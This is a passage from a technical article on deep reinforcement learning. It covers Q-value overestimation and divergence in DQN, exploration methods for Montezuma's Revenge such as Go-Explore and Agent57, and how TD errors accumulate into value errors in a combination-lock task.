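Soft divergence was common, though, and its frequency depended heavily on the target. With the plain Q-learning target, where the current network both chooses and scores the next action, 61 per cent of runs produced impossible values. The share fell to 33 per cent when an old copy of the network chose the action and the current network scored it, and to about 10 per cent with the Double DQN target, which reverses these roles. DQN's own target was also among the more stable ones, so its usual overestimation is mostly a milder fault than divergence.

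These figures show that overestimation and the triad both contribute to the instability, whereas the Double DQN paper attributed it to overestimation and not to the triad. Reducing the bias from taking the maximum helped even when the current network scored the actions, and scoring them with an older copy of the network helped further.

The other settings mattered too. For the plain Q-learning target, the shares were:

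| Setting | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| 1-step return | 94% |
| 10-step return | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
| Larger network | 67% |
| Uniform replay | 52% |
| Strongly prioritised replay | 77% |

Prioritised replay, which samples steps with large TD errors more often, makes the data more off-policy. It raised the share from 2 to 23 per cent even with the Double DQN target. The team had expected a larger network to behave more like a table, so the result for network size surprised them. Larger networks still scored better.

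Runs with impossible value estimates generally played badly. But van Hasselt and colleagues also found runs with estimates around 1,000 and reasonably good scores, and concluded that the ranking of the actions was still roughly correct. The best-scoring combination used the plain Q-learning target, 10-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, so these results describe early learning.

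### Three senses of a good estimate

An agent can play decently even when it estimates a value of 1,000 and the maximum possible is 100, because value estimates can be good in one sense and bad in another. Suppose a state has two actions whose true values are 3 and 2. Estimates of 1,003 and 1,002 are far too high but rank the actions correctly, so the agent chooses the better one. If the estimates are instead 2 and 3, their average is correct but the agent picks the worse action. Estimates are accurate everywhere only if they are close to the true values for every state and action, including those the agent rarely encounters.

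Accurate value estimates for every action also keep the best action ranked first, provided that each error is less than half the gap between the best action's value and the next best. In Seaquest, where that gap averages 0.04 and values are about 15, errors must stay below 0.02, or roughly one part in 750.

The Atari evidence is clearest for average values, which DQN overestimated in every game tested. Double DQN's estimates were closer to the real scores but still biased. The evidence that the agents rank actions correctly is indirect but favourable in many games, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value could hardly score well unless the ranking were right at the decisions that matter. At other decisions, the ranking seems fragile. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a handful of updates changes the top-ranked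 action in a large fraction of states. Agents can probably tolerate this because many of the swaps are between actions of nearly equal value.

These experiments don't show that the value estimates are accurate everywhere. The returns came only from states the agent reached in its own play and the actions it took there, so the values of most other state-action pairs went unchecked. DQN's weak results in games started from human positions suggest that even its ranking of actions gets worse in less familiar states. Worst-case error matters most when an attacker can choose the input.

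### Value learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the Bellman target and changed how the network represents and fits it. Most of a Q-value is shared by all actions in a state, while the choice of action depends on small differences between their values. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore added a final layer, with no weights, that multiplies the average of the network's outputs and leaves their differences unchanged. With a multiplier of 3, outputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. A single update then moves the values of all actions in a state together. A modern DQN overestimated values in all 57 games, and the layer reduced the overestimation in every one. In most games it also widened the gap between the top two actions relative to the size of the values. The agent with this layer matched DQN's best overall score in under 40 per cent of the training time.

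Another line of work replaces the squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifying images. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each. The Q-value is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities, and the target is a bell curve spread over about six bins. With one type of large network, scores rose by about 30 per cent when each network learned a single Atari game. They rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many games. The team attributes the gains to better handling of noisy and moving targets.

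*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical reason to use cross-entropy losses. It proves that average absolute error is a better guide than squared error to how far a policy falls short of the best one, and that cross-entropy losses fit absolute error more closely. The paper's experiments use linear methods, so they support the theory more than they explain the gains of deep networks. *Start Classifying* (2026) applies these losses beyond games, to the value networks used in reinforcement learning of language models.

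Researchers have also asked whether value learning improves predictably with computing power, as language models do. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, varied σ, the number of training updates per step of experience. The data needed to reach a given score followed a power law with a floor:

$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

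Here α and β are constants fitted to each task. More updates reduce the amount of data needed, but never below the minimum D_min. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a similar term for network size. Their formula was off by 18 per cent on average for settings outside the range they had fitted. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports power laws linking computing power to the best network size, batch size and learning rate.

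Fu and colleagues also found one reason why larger networks help. In small networks, larger training batches lowered the TD error on the training data but often raised it on steps held back from training. They then trained separate networks to copy the targets. Networks of every size had high errors on the held-back steps when copying a small network's targets, but even fairly small networks could learn a large network's targets. The main limit was therefore the quality of the bootstrapped targets.

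The studies by Rybkin, Fu and colleagues cover simulated robots, not Atari, and mostly use actor-critic methods, in which one network (the critic) predicts Q-values and another chooses the action. They measure scores and TD errors, so the predictable scaling they report does not imply accurate values. Scaling also depends on the right architecture. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) found in *TQL* that simply enlarging a transformer, the type of network behind language models, made value learning unstable. Once they controlled how narrowly the network concentrated its attention, performance rose by up to 43 per cent from the smallest size to the largest.

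Runaway values also still occur. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, deliberately trained wide critics without normalisation, at four updates per step. They stopped any run whose loss or values exploded, which happened in 31 of 64 runs on a simulated walking robot and 11 of 32 on a four-legged one. How fast values grew in the first 15,000 of 80,000 steps largely predicted which runs would fail soonest. In another 32 pairs of runs on the walking robot, 17 of the critics without LayerNorm, the rescaling step that PQN also uses, exploded, while none of those with it did. But the LayerNorm agents finished with a lower median score.

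## Montezuma's Revenge: finding a reward that random play never reaches

Double DQN predicted values more accurately than DQN, but both scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. More accurate prediction doesn't help an agent that never receives a reward. Later methods scored more than a million points, and most of that gain came from new ways of reaching rewards rather than new ways of learning from them.

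### The first room

The player steers an explorer through a labyrinth of traps, monsters and locked doors. The game has three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. The first reward is 100 points for collecting a golden key in the first room. To reach it, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the explorer must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more ladder. The explorer must then return almost to the starting point, where the key opens one of two doors for another 300 points.

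A DQN agent chooses among 18 joystick actions fifteen times a second. If reaching the key required ten particular actions in a row, a random player would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion (18¹⁰) attempts. The real odds are better because many routes and timings work. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) report that DQN scored an average of 0.02 on a slightly randomised version of the game. At 100 points per key, that is at most one key in 5,000 games. The agent had trained on 200 million game frames, or 50 million decisions, the same amount as in the 2015 experiment.

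Hosu and Rebedea (2016) point out in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* that Montezuma's Revenge also has no penalty for standing still. In Pong or Breakout, an idle agent soon loses points or the game, so even bad play gives it something to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can wait indefinitely, and losing a life doesn't lower the score.

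### Exploration, credit assignment and choice

The 2015 DQN paper put the failure down to a need for longer-range planning. That description runs together three difficulties with different remedies.

Exploration is the problem of reaching a reward at all. Credit assignment, or tracing a reward back to the moves that led to it, can start only once the agent has reached one. To then choose well, the agent must have learned values that rank the right action first.

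A game can have one of these difficulties without the others. If the explorer started next to the key, random play would soon reach it. In the Atari game Skiing, every run ends with a score, so the agent always has a reward to learn from but must work out which early turns made the run slow.

### How far a discounted reward reaches

The discount factor affects both credit assignment and the choice of actions. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for DQN's γ = 0.99, so the agent's effective horizon is about 100 decisions, or just under 7 seconds. A reward 600 decisions (40 seconds) away counts for only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, of its size. Delays on this scale are realistic. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes rewards in this game as hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

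Suppose the reward is 1 after clipping. If the agent steps off the route and back again, it reaches the reward after 602 decisions instead of 600. The table shows how much this detour reduces the reward's discounted value at different discount factors.

| γ | Reach | Value of a reward 600 decisions away | Value lost by wasting two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 decisions (7 seconds) | 0.0024 | 0.00005 |
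| 0.997 | 333 decisions (22 seconds) | 0.16 | 0.0010 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 decisions (67 seconds) | 0.55 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 decisions (11 minutes) | 0.94 | 0.0002 |

At γ = 0.99, errors below 0.000024 would guarantee that the direct route ranks above the detour. Raising γ helps at first because the late reward counts for more. But when γ is very close to 1, a short delay barely reduces the discounted reward, so the values of the two actions get closer again.

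Discounting does not explain DQN's score of 0, however, because rewards of 0 add up to 0 at any γ.

### Starting closer to the reward

Hosu and Rebedea shortened the distance to the reward by starting each training game from one of 100 positions saved from a human player's games. They also limited training games to 30 seconds so that the replay memory would not fill up with records of the character standing still.

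The test started games from 100 positions taken from human play. DQN averaged 379 points, against 177 for random play. Random play, which scores 0 from the normal start, therefore earns points when the rewards are close, and DQN can learn from them. In the first room, the trained agent climbed the leftmost ladder and took the key. It did not learn to avoid monsters, which Hosu and Rebedea attribute mostly to the lack of any penalty in the score.

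A second experiment added recordings of human play to the training data. The recordings covered 1.2 million frames, about five and a half hours, and supplied half of every training batch. The agent scored 218, only slightly more than random play. However, it trained for 15 million frames instead of 50 million, so the two methods were not tested equally.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added rewards between the start and the key. Their agent, h-DQN, has two Q-networks. The upper network uses the screen to pick a goal, such as a ladder, a door or the key. The lower network takes the screen and the goal and chooses joystick actions until the explorer reaches the goal or the game ends. The lower network receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, while the upper network learns from the game's own points.

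This arrangement makes both exploration and credit assignment easier. Random actions are much more likely to reach the nearest ladder than the key, so the lower network receives rewards early. The upper network discounts once per goal instead of once per joystick action, so a reward five goals away keeps about 95 per cent of its value, even if hundreds of actions lie in between.

h-DQN learned to score about 400 points per game, which is the key plus the first door. But the team had to build an object detector by hand to supply the possible goals. They list automatic discovery of objects and a short-term memory among the things the agent would still need to solve the whole game.

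They also tested the idea, without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and each attempt to move right has a 50 per cent chance of taking it left instead. The game ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning settled for the easily found 0.01 instead of pursuing the larger reward. The two-level version averaged 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state in only one game in five.

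### Rewarding the agent for reaching new places

An agent could also explore without human positions or goals if it earned a bonus for reaching places it had seldom visited. Counting visits to each screen doesn't work directly in Atari, since the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derived a "pseudo-count" from a simple image model that assigns a probability to every screen:

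$$\hat{N}(x)=\frac{\rho(x)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(x)\bigr)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

Here ρ(x) is the probability of screen x before the model trains on it, and ρ′(x) is the probability afterwards. If the probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the formula gives a count of 1, as if the screen had appeared once among 100. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a higher count even if it has never appeared before.

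The bonus for a screen with an estimated visit count of N̂ is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). It is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 at a count of 1, and 0.005 at a count of 100. The team added it to the reward in Double DQN. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while the agent without it had visited two rooms. With the bonus, the average rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one of the five runs consistently scored 6,600.

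Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues blended the bootstrapped target with the total reward the agent went on to collect. Once the agent could reach rewards, credit assignment became a separate limit. Without the blend, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than an agent with no bonus, but its value estimates got worse and its performance soon declined.

The treatment of lost lives also made a large difference. When the team added the same bonus to A3C, an actor-critic method, the agent averaged 1,127 points if training continued across lost lives. It averaged only 143 if every lost life counted as the end of a game, as in the 2015 DQN team's training.

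Burda and colleagues replaced the count with a prediction error, in a method called random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network trains on the agent's past screens to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the second network's error, which tends to be small on familiar screens and large on new ones.

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second network's task contains no randomness. This avoids a known problem with agents that earn a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the next picture is always unpredictable.

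In one experiment, agents trained on the exploration bonus alone, without the game's points. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700, and one run explored 21 rooms. The agents collected keys because keys open doors to new rooms. They found thousands of points without learning from the score, which is strong evidence that exploration was the main barrier. Their scores were not consistently high, though, because an action stops earning a bonus once it becomes familiar.

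When trained on the game's points as well as the bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues got better results with a higher discount factor for the game's points than for the bonus. Their agents used no human play and, in most experiments, trained on nearly two billion frames. They learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than Q-learning. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving the policy from Q-values.

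### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses in novelty bonuses. An agent may lose track of a promising place (detachment), for instance because the bonus there fades before the agent has explored what lies beyond. Random exploratory actions may also keep the agent from getting back to a distant place (derailment).

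Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. The basic version shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return there immediately by restoring the saved state of the game emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, each with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the one before.
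4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is better.

Step 3 is still random play, but it begins from a different starting point, as in the experiment with human positions. Unlike that experiment, Go-Explore finds its starting points itself. A lucky jump has to succeed only once, because the program can then restart from where the jump landed.

This phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to match or beat the recorded routes under sticky actions, a form of randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. The trained agents averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier method under comparable conditions and 4,753 for an average human.

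The score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million, when the archive described places by level, room, position and keys held, which small hand-written programs read from the screen. Another version used no emulator resets and instead trained a network with PPO to return to archived places. It averaged 97,728 points, also with the hand-written description. Resets therefore let the search use much less computation, but returning to an archived place before exploring also works without them.

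### Agent57 and the delayed reward in Skiing

Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. It still learns Q-values, and it uses neither human play nor emulator resets.

The agent learns 32 policies with different settings. Each setting pairs a weight β for novelty, between 0 and 0.3, with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. Policies with little weight on novelty get the high discount factors, because the game's rewards may be far apart, while novelty rewards are frequent. Separate networks estimate the value of game points and the value of novelty:

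$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{game}}(s,a)+\beta\,Q_{\text{novelty}}(s,a)$$

The team tested this separation in an empty room where picking up a coin ends the game. A policy rewarded for the coin should go straight to it, while a policy rewarded for novelty should avoid it and keep walking. A single shared network had difficulty learning both as the novelty reward grew, but separate networks performed much better.

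At the start of each game, a selection program picks one of the 32 settings, usually one that has recently brought high scores. This lets the agent explore heavily at first and switch to longer-term scoring later, or use a different balance for each Atari title.

In Skiing, the player goes downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The reward comes only at the end and depends on that time. The next table compares Agent57 with R2D2, an earlier Q-learning agent with memory, and NGU ("Never Give Up"), which adds a novelty reward to R2D2. Skiing scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

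| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −17,098 |
| R2D2 | 567 | −10,784 |
| R2D2 with γ = 0.9999 | 1,665 | −4,596 |
| NGU with separate networks | 11,540 | −19,818 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | −4,203 |
| Average human | 4,753 | −4,337 |

A high discount factor brought R2D2 close to the human score in Skiing, but it still scored far below humans in Montezuma's Revenge. Novelty rewards helped in Montezuma's Revenge but not in Skiing, where NGU scored worse than random play. These results are good evidence that exploration and credit assignment are separate problems, although most of the scores are averages of only three runs.

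Using γ = 0.9999 for every game made R2D2 unstable and lowered its overall performance, so Agent57's ability to choose a discount factor for each game matters. The long delay also meant that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to pass the human score in Skiing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes the returns vary more and so requires more data.

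Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 was tested under easier conditions, because its games were mostly deterministic and lacked the sticky actions that Go-Explore's trained agents faced. The scores in the following table are therefore more useful for seeing how large each advance was than for ranking the methods.

| Method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Q-learning? | Resets or human input |
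|---|---|---|---|
| DQN from human positions | 379 | Yes | Resets to positions from human play |
| h-DQN | about 400 | Yes, at two levels | Hand-built object detector |
| Double DQN with count-based bonus | 3,439 | Yes | None |
| Random network distillation, bonus only | 6,700 (best score) | No | None |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | Yes | None |
| Go-Explore, coarse pictures | 43,791 | No | Emulator resets |
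| Go-Explore without resets | 97,728 | No | Hand-written description of places |
| Go-Explore, detailed places | 1,731,645 | No | Emulator resets and hand-written description |

Later work reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME scored 83,683 in the game Alien after a billion frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 after the same number of frames. Agent57 reached 252,890 after 90 billion frames.

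### MuZero: search without a reward to find

Look-ahead alone is not enough to find the reward in Montezuma's Revenge. MuZero, the system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of each game and uses it to compare possible continuations before each move. In the comparison that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published, MuZero had the highest average score relative to humans over the 57 games, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge.

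MuZero also scored 0 in Pitfall, another game with rare rewards, and 0.4 in Venture, where the human score is 1,188. In Skiing it did worse than random play. A likely explanation for the zeros is that MuZero learns to predict rewards from its own experience. If it has never picked up a key, its model has no basis for predicting that doing so earns points, and a search using that model finds no reward on any route.

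MuZero's score shows that a strong search through a learned model can still fail when the agent has no effective way to explore. It does not rule out every kind of search. Go-Explore also searches, but it does so in the real game and saves places it has reached because they are new, even when they have brought no points.

### Why many games need little look-ahead

DQN does so well elsewhere with random exploration and no search, which is puzzling because an agent choosing among A actions for T decisions may, in the worst case, have to try almost all A^T sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined why the worst case is so uncommon. They built complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 deterministic tasks lasting between 10 and 200 decisions, including shortened versions of 67 Atari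 games.

These tables make it possible to calculate the exact value of each action for a player who moves at random afterwards. In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player who always takes the action with the highest such value plays optimally. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

A delayed reward does not by itself make a task hard to explore. Suppose a game has ten decisions with two options each, every right choice is worth one point, and the player receives all the points at the end. A player who makes the right first move and then plays randomly scores 5.5 points on average, compared with 4.5 after a wrong first move. A few dozen random games will usually show the difference, although the reward comes nine decisions later.

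Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure by analysing a simple procedure. At each decision, the procedure tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play m times, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. It needs T²A^k m steps in total, which one can rewrite as

$$T^2A^H,\qquad H=k+\log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It combines the depth of the search with the number of random games needed to tell good moves from bad ones. For the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. DQN and PPO each solved this task in fewer than 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps.

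Across the tasks that DQN solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.74, compared with 0.15 for the worst-case formula. Calculating the measure requires a complete table of the game, and it doesn't account for randomness in the game or a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. For full-length games, the team could only compare the simple procedure directly with DQN and PPO. It beat both in two of seven Atari games and one of them in three more.

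Montezuma's Revenge resembles the team's example of a sparse reward, in which only one sequence of T actions earns anything. If a player has A actions to choose from at each step and moves at random after the first, the right first action has a value of 1/A^(T−1) and every other action has a value of 0. These values rank the right action first, but an agent would need on the order of A^(T−1) random games to discover this, so the effective horizon is about as long as the game itself.

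## A combination lock shows how value errors add up

An agent that never picks up the key in Montezuma's Revenge has no reward to learn from, so its score of 0 doesn't measure how well Q-learning handles a long route when its data include one. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests this separately, using a small long-horizon task and giving the agent data on every action in every state.

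### A task with nothing left to explore

The combination-lock task has H states in a fixed order and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy gets there in the fewest steps. The order of the states and the correct actions are random but don't change during training. The network's input is a string of bits that identifies the state (9 bits for 512 states, 12 for 4,096). Because the order is random, similar strings may identify states at opposite ends of the lock, and the network has to memorise all H correct actions.

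A player choosing at random would open a lock of 512 states about once in 2⁵¹² attempts. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it learns offline from a fixed set of recorded steps that covers all 2H state-action pairs evenly. Poor exploration therefore can't be the cause of any failure. Discounting can't be either, because the team set γ to 1.

The lock's true Q-values are also known, unlike those of Atari games. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives them for its own version of the task. If the agent has passed i states, the correct action has a value of −(H − i), which is minus the number of steps left. The wrong action has a value of −(H + 1), because it takes one step and the agent must then open the whole lock.

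The gap between the two actions is thus i + 1 points. In the last state of a 512-state lock the values are −1 and −513, and in the first state they are −512 and −513. Telling the actions apart is hardest at the start, where a mistake wastes only one step. But if an agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value, a single wrong ranking will keep it from ever reaching the goal, because it will repeat the mistake each time it returns to that state.

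### Similar TD errors, different value errors

Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. One used the ordinary 1-step target, and the other added up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. The value at the start of a 4,096-state lock therefore depends on a chain of 4,096 bootstrapped predictions in the 1-step version and 64 in the 64-step version. Both agents used double Q-learning to limit overestimation, had three layers of 512 units and trained for 5 million updates.

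As the locks got longer, the 1-step agent's success rate fell faster than the other agent's. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the 1-step agent's value errors were much larger. Within a single episode, these errors grew with distance from the goal.

A lack of network capacity is unlikely to explain the 1-step agent's value errors, because a network of the same size learned good values along the correct path from 64-step targets. Park and colleagues also tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network, but none of these changes helped much.

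The comparison of success rates favors the 64-step agent in one respect, because its data consist of runs of 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones. A wrong first action is followed by 63 more wrong ones, so its target becomes −64 − H instead of −1 − H. This widens the gap between the two actions in the first state from 1 point to 64, which makes them easier to rank. The team had a good reason to use separate data, since the 1-step agent did worse on the 64-step recordings and the 64-step agent can't learn from isolated steps. The difference in value errors is the cleaner result, because the team compared the predictions with the true number of steps remaining.

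### Deriving the error law

Xu and colleagues derive a formula that connects TD errors to value errors. Let Q_t be the network's value for the correct action at step t, and let Q*_t be the true value. The TD error, with the current network's prediction on both sides, is

$$\delta_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$$

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly:

$$0 = Q^*_t - r_t - Q^*_{t+1}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. With Δ_t = Q_t − Q*_t for the value error, this leaves

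$$\delta_t = \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_t = \delta_t + \Delta_{t+1}$$

The value error at one step is its own TD error plus the value error at the next step. Applying the same rule to Δ_{t+1}, then to Δ_{t+2}, and so on up to the goal, where the value is known and the error is 0, gives

$$\Delta_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{H-1}$$

This equation is exact and holds for any network at any point in training. The errors tend to be largest far from the goal because the sum has the most terms there.

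How large the sum becomes depends on the signs of the TD errors. Three errors of +0.1 add up to 0.3, while +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 add up to only 0.1. Xu and colleagues treat the TD errors as random, with an average of zero and little correlation between steps. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the products of different errors then roughly cancel, and only the H squared errors remain. Each has an average equal to the TD loss L, so

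$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_0^2] \approx H L, \qquad \text{typical error at the start} \approx \sqrt{H L}$$

A loss of 0.01 means a typical TD error of 0.1. At that loss, the law gives a typical value error at the start of √5.12, or about 2.3, for a lock with 512 states, and √40.96, or 6.4, for one with 4,096 states.

Bellman errors (the average TD error for a given state and action) that all have the same sign add up to a value error without cancelling. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* gives an example with γ = 0.99. If every Q-value is too high by 1, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel, leaving a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each Q-value is too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman error is about 1. The value errors are the same size in both cases, but the first network appears a hundred times more accurate when judged by its Bellman error. With this γ, an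 average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

### When the square-root law fails

Xu and colleagues trained a 1-step agent for a million updates on locks of 512 to 4,096 states and measured the typical value error over all states and actions. On clean data, the error grew about 1,000-fold between the smallest and largest locks, while the law predicts growth by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The experiment confirms that value errors increase with the horizon, but it doesn't support the square-root rate.

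The exact sum still holds, so the TD errors must have changed. For the square-root law to give a thousandfold increase, the typical TD error would have to be about 350 times larger in the longer lock. The law assumes that the typical error stays the same, which is doubtful here because the same network must memorise eight times as many states, with values over a range eight times as wide, in the same number of updates.

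The appendix to *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* lists conditions under which the value error grows at a rate other than √H. It can grow more slowly if the TD errors are negatively correlated, because they partly cancel. If the TD errors have constant size and the same sign, the value error grows in proportion to H, but that would still be only an eightfold increase between the two locks.

If a network shrinks its predictions slightly towards zero, the error can grow faster than the length of the lock. All rewards in the lock are negative, so this shrinkage makes every value too high. Xu and colleagues describe it with a TD error of −κQ_t, where κ is the strength of the shrinkage. If κ is 0.001, the value at the start of a 512-state lock settles at about −401, which is 111 too high. In a 4,096-state lock it settles at about −983, which is about 3,100 too high. The error is therefore about 28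 times larger in a lock eight times as long.

Another cause on their list is the delay of the target network, and a rough calculation suggests that it matters a good deal. Both papers list a target update rate of 0.005, so the target network moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network after each update. If the Q-network fits its targets perfectly and all values start at 0, each new value far from the goal is one point below the target network's value for the next state. The target network closes 0.5 per cent of that gap per update, so the values fall by only 0.005 points each time. They need about 100,000 updates to reach −512 and about 820,000 to reach −4,096.

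In states where the values are still falling, the loss is zero because the network matches its delayed targets. But consecutive states have the same predicted value when they should differ by 1, so the TD error computed with the current network is +1 at every such step. Because these errors all have the same sign, they add up to the full amount the values still have to fall.

Even under these ideal conditions, training on the longest lock in Xu and colleagues' experiment would barely finish with a million updates. Unfinished training may therefore account for much of the thousandfold increase. Park and colleagues' 5 million updates allow more time, although a real network also takes time to fit each target. With 64-step targets, the values can fall 64 times as fast.

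Large value errors also don't always lead to wrong actions. At the start of the lock, an error of 6.4 can leave the ranking of the two actions unchanged, even though their values differ by only 1 point. The wrong action leads back to the start, so its target includes the same error. If the correct action's value is 6.4 too high, the wrong action's value is too high by almost the same amount, and the correct action still ranks higher.

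The same cancellation happens further along. To reverse the ranking after i states, the TD errors of those i states and of the wrong action must add up to more than i + 1, an average of more than 1 per step. Random TD errors of about 0.1 would almost never do this. But in states that training has not yet reached because of the target network's delay, the TD errors are exactly 1 and both actions have the same predicted value. This fits the 1-step agent's failures better than a slow build-up of small random errors. In tasks where a wrong action leads to an unrelated state, the two errors need not cancel, and smaller errors could be enough to reverse the ranking.

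A discount factor below 1 limits how far errors accumulate, because it also discounts later TD errors. With γ = 0.99 and random TD errors of 0.1, the value error levels off at about 0.7 however long the lock is. But discounting also shrinks the gap the agent needs to detect between the two actions in the first state, from 1 to γ^H. The gap is 0.006 for 512 states and about 10⁻¹⁸ for 4,096 states.

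### What longer targets gain and what they cost

An n-step target reduces the number of bootstrapped predictions between the start and the goal from H to H/n. If the loss stays at 0.01, the typical error at the start of a 4,096-state lock falls from 6.4 with 1-step targets to √(64 × 0.01), or 0.8, with 64-step targets.

The drawback of a long target is that it depends on the recorded actions between its start and the point where it bootstraps. A 64-step target includes the reward for the first action and the rewards that followed the next 63 recorded actions. If some of those later actions were bad, the target underestimates the value of the first action.

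Xu and colleagues add this bias to their law:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_0^2] \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L_n + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 c^2$$

Here L_n is the loss for n-step targets, and c is the average number of points lost per recorded action in a target, compared with following the target policy. The bias term has a factor of H² because bad actions always lower the target, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The table gives the typical error at the start of a 4,096-state lock if the loss is 0.01 for every target length.

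| Average loss per recorded action (c) | 1-step target | 8-step target | 64-step target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 points | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 points | 6.4 | 35.9 | 40.3 |

Longer targets help a lot when the recorded actions are perfect and somewhat when they are nearly perfect. But if each recorded action loses a hundredth of a point on average, even an 8-step target gives an error several times larger than a 1-step target does.

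To test this trade-off, Xu and colleagues recorded runs of up to 64 steps from every state and action, taking the correct action at every step after the first. They then randomly replaced each later action with the wrong one, with a probability between 0 and 2.2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the lowest rate above zero, 88 per cent of the full-length runs had no added mistakes, compared with 25 per cent at the highest rate.

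On clean data, 64-step targets avoided the large errors of the 1-step agent, but the 64-step agent's values diverged with any corruption. The corruption had no effect on the 1-step agent, because a wrong action in the data is just another action whose value it has to learn.

A mistake sends the agent back to the start of the lock, which helps to explain how 0.2 per cent of bad actions can do so much damage. About one 64-step run in eight contains such a mistake. The network can't predict which runs will contain one, so it learns an average over both kinds, as if even the best player had a one-in-eight chance of starting again in every block of 64 steps. Such a player would need roughly 900 steps to open a 512-state lock. For 4,096 states, it would need more than a million, because it would have to get through 64 blocks in a row without a mistake. The 64-step targets therefore push the estimated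 value at the start towards less than −1,000,000, when the true value is −4,096.

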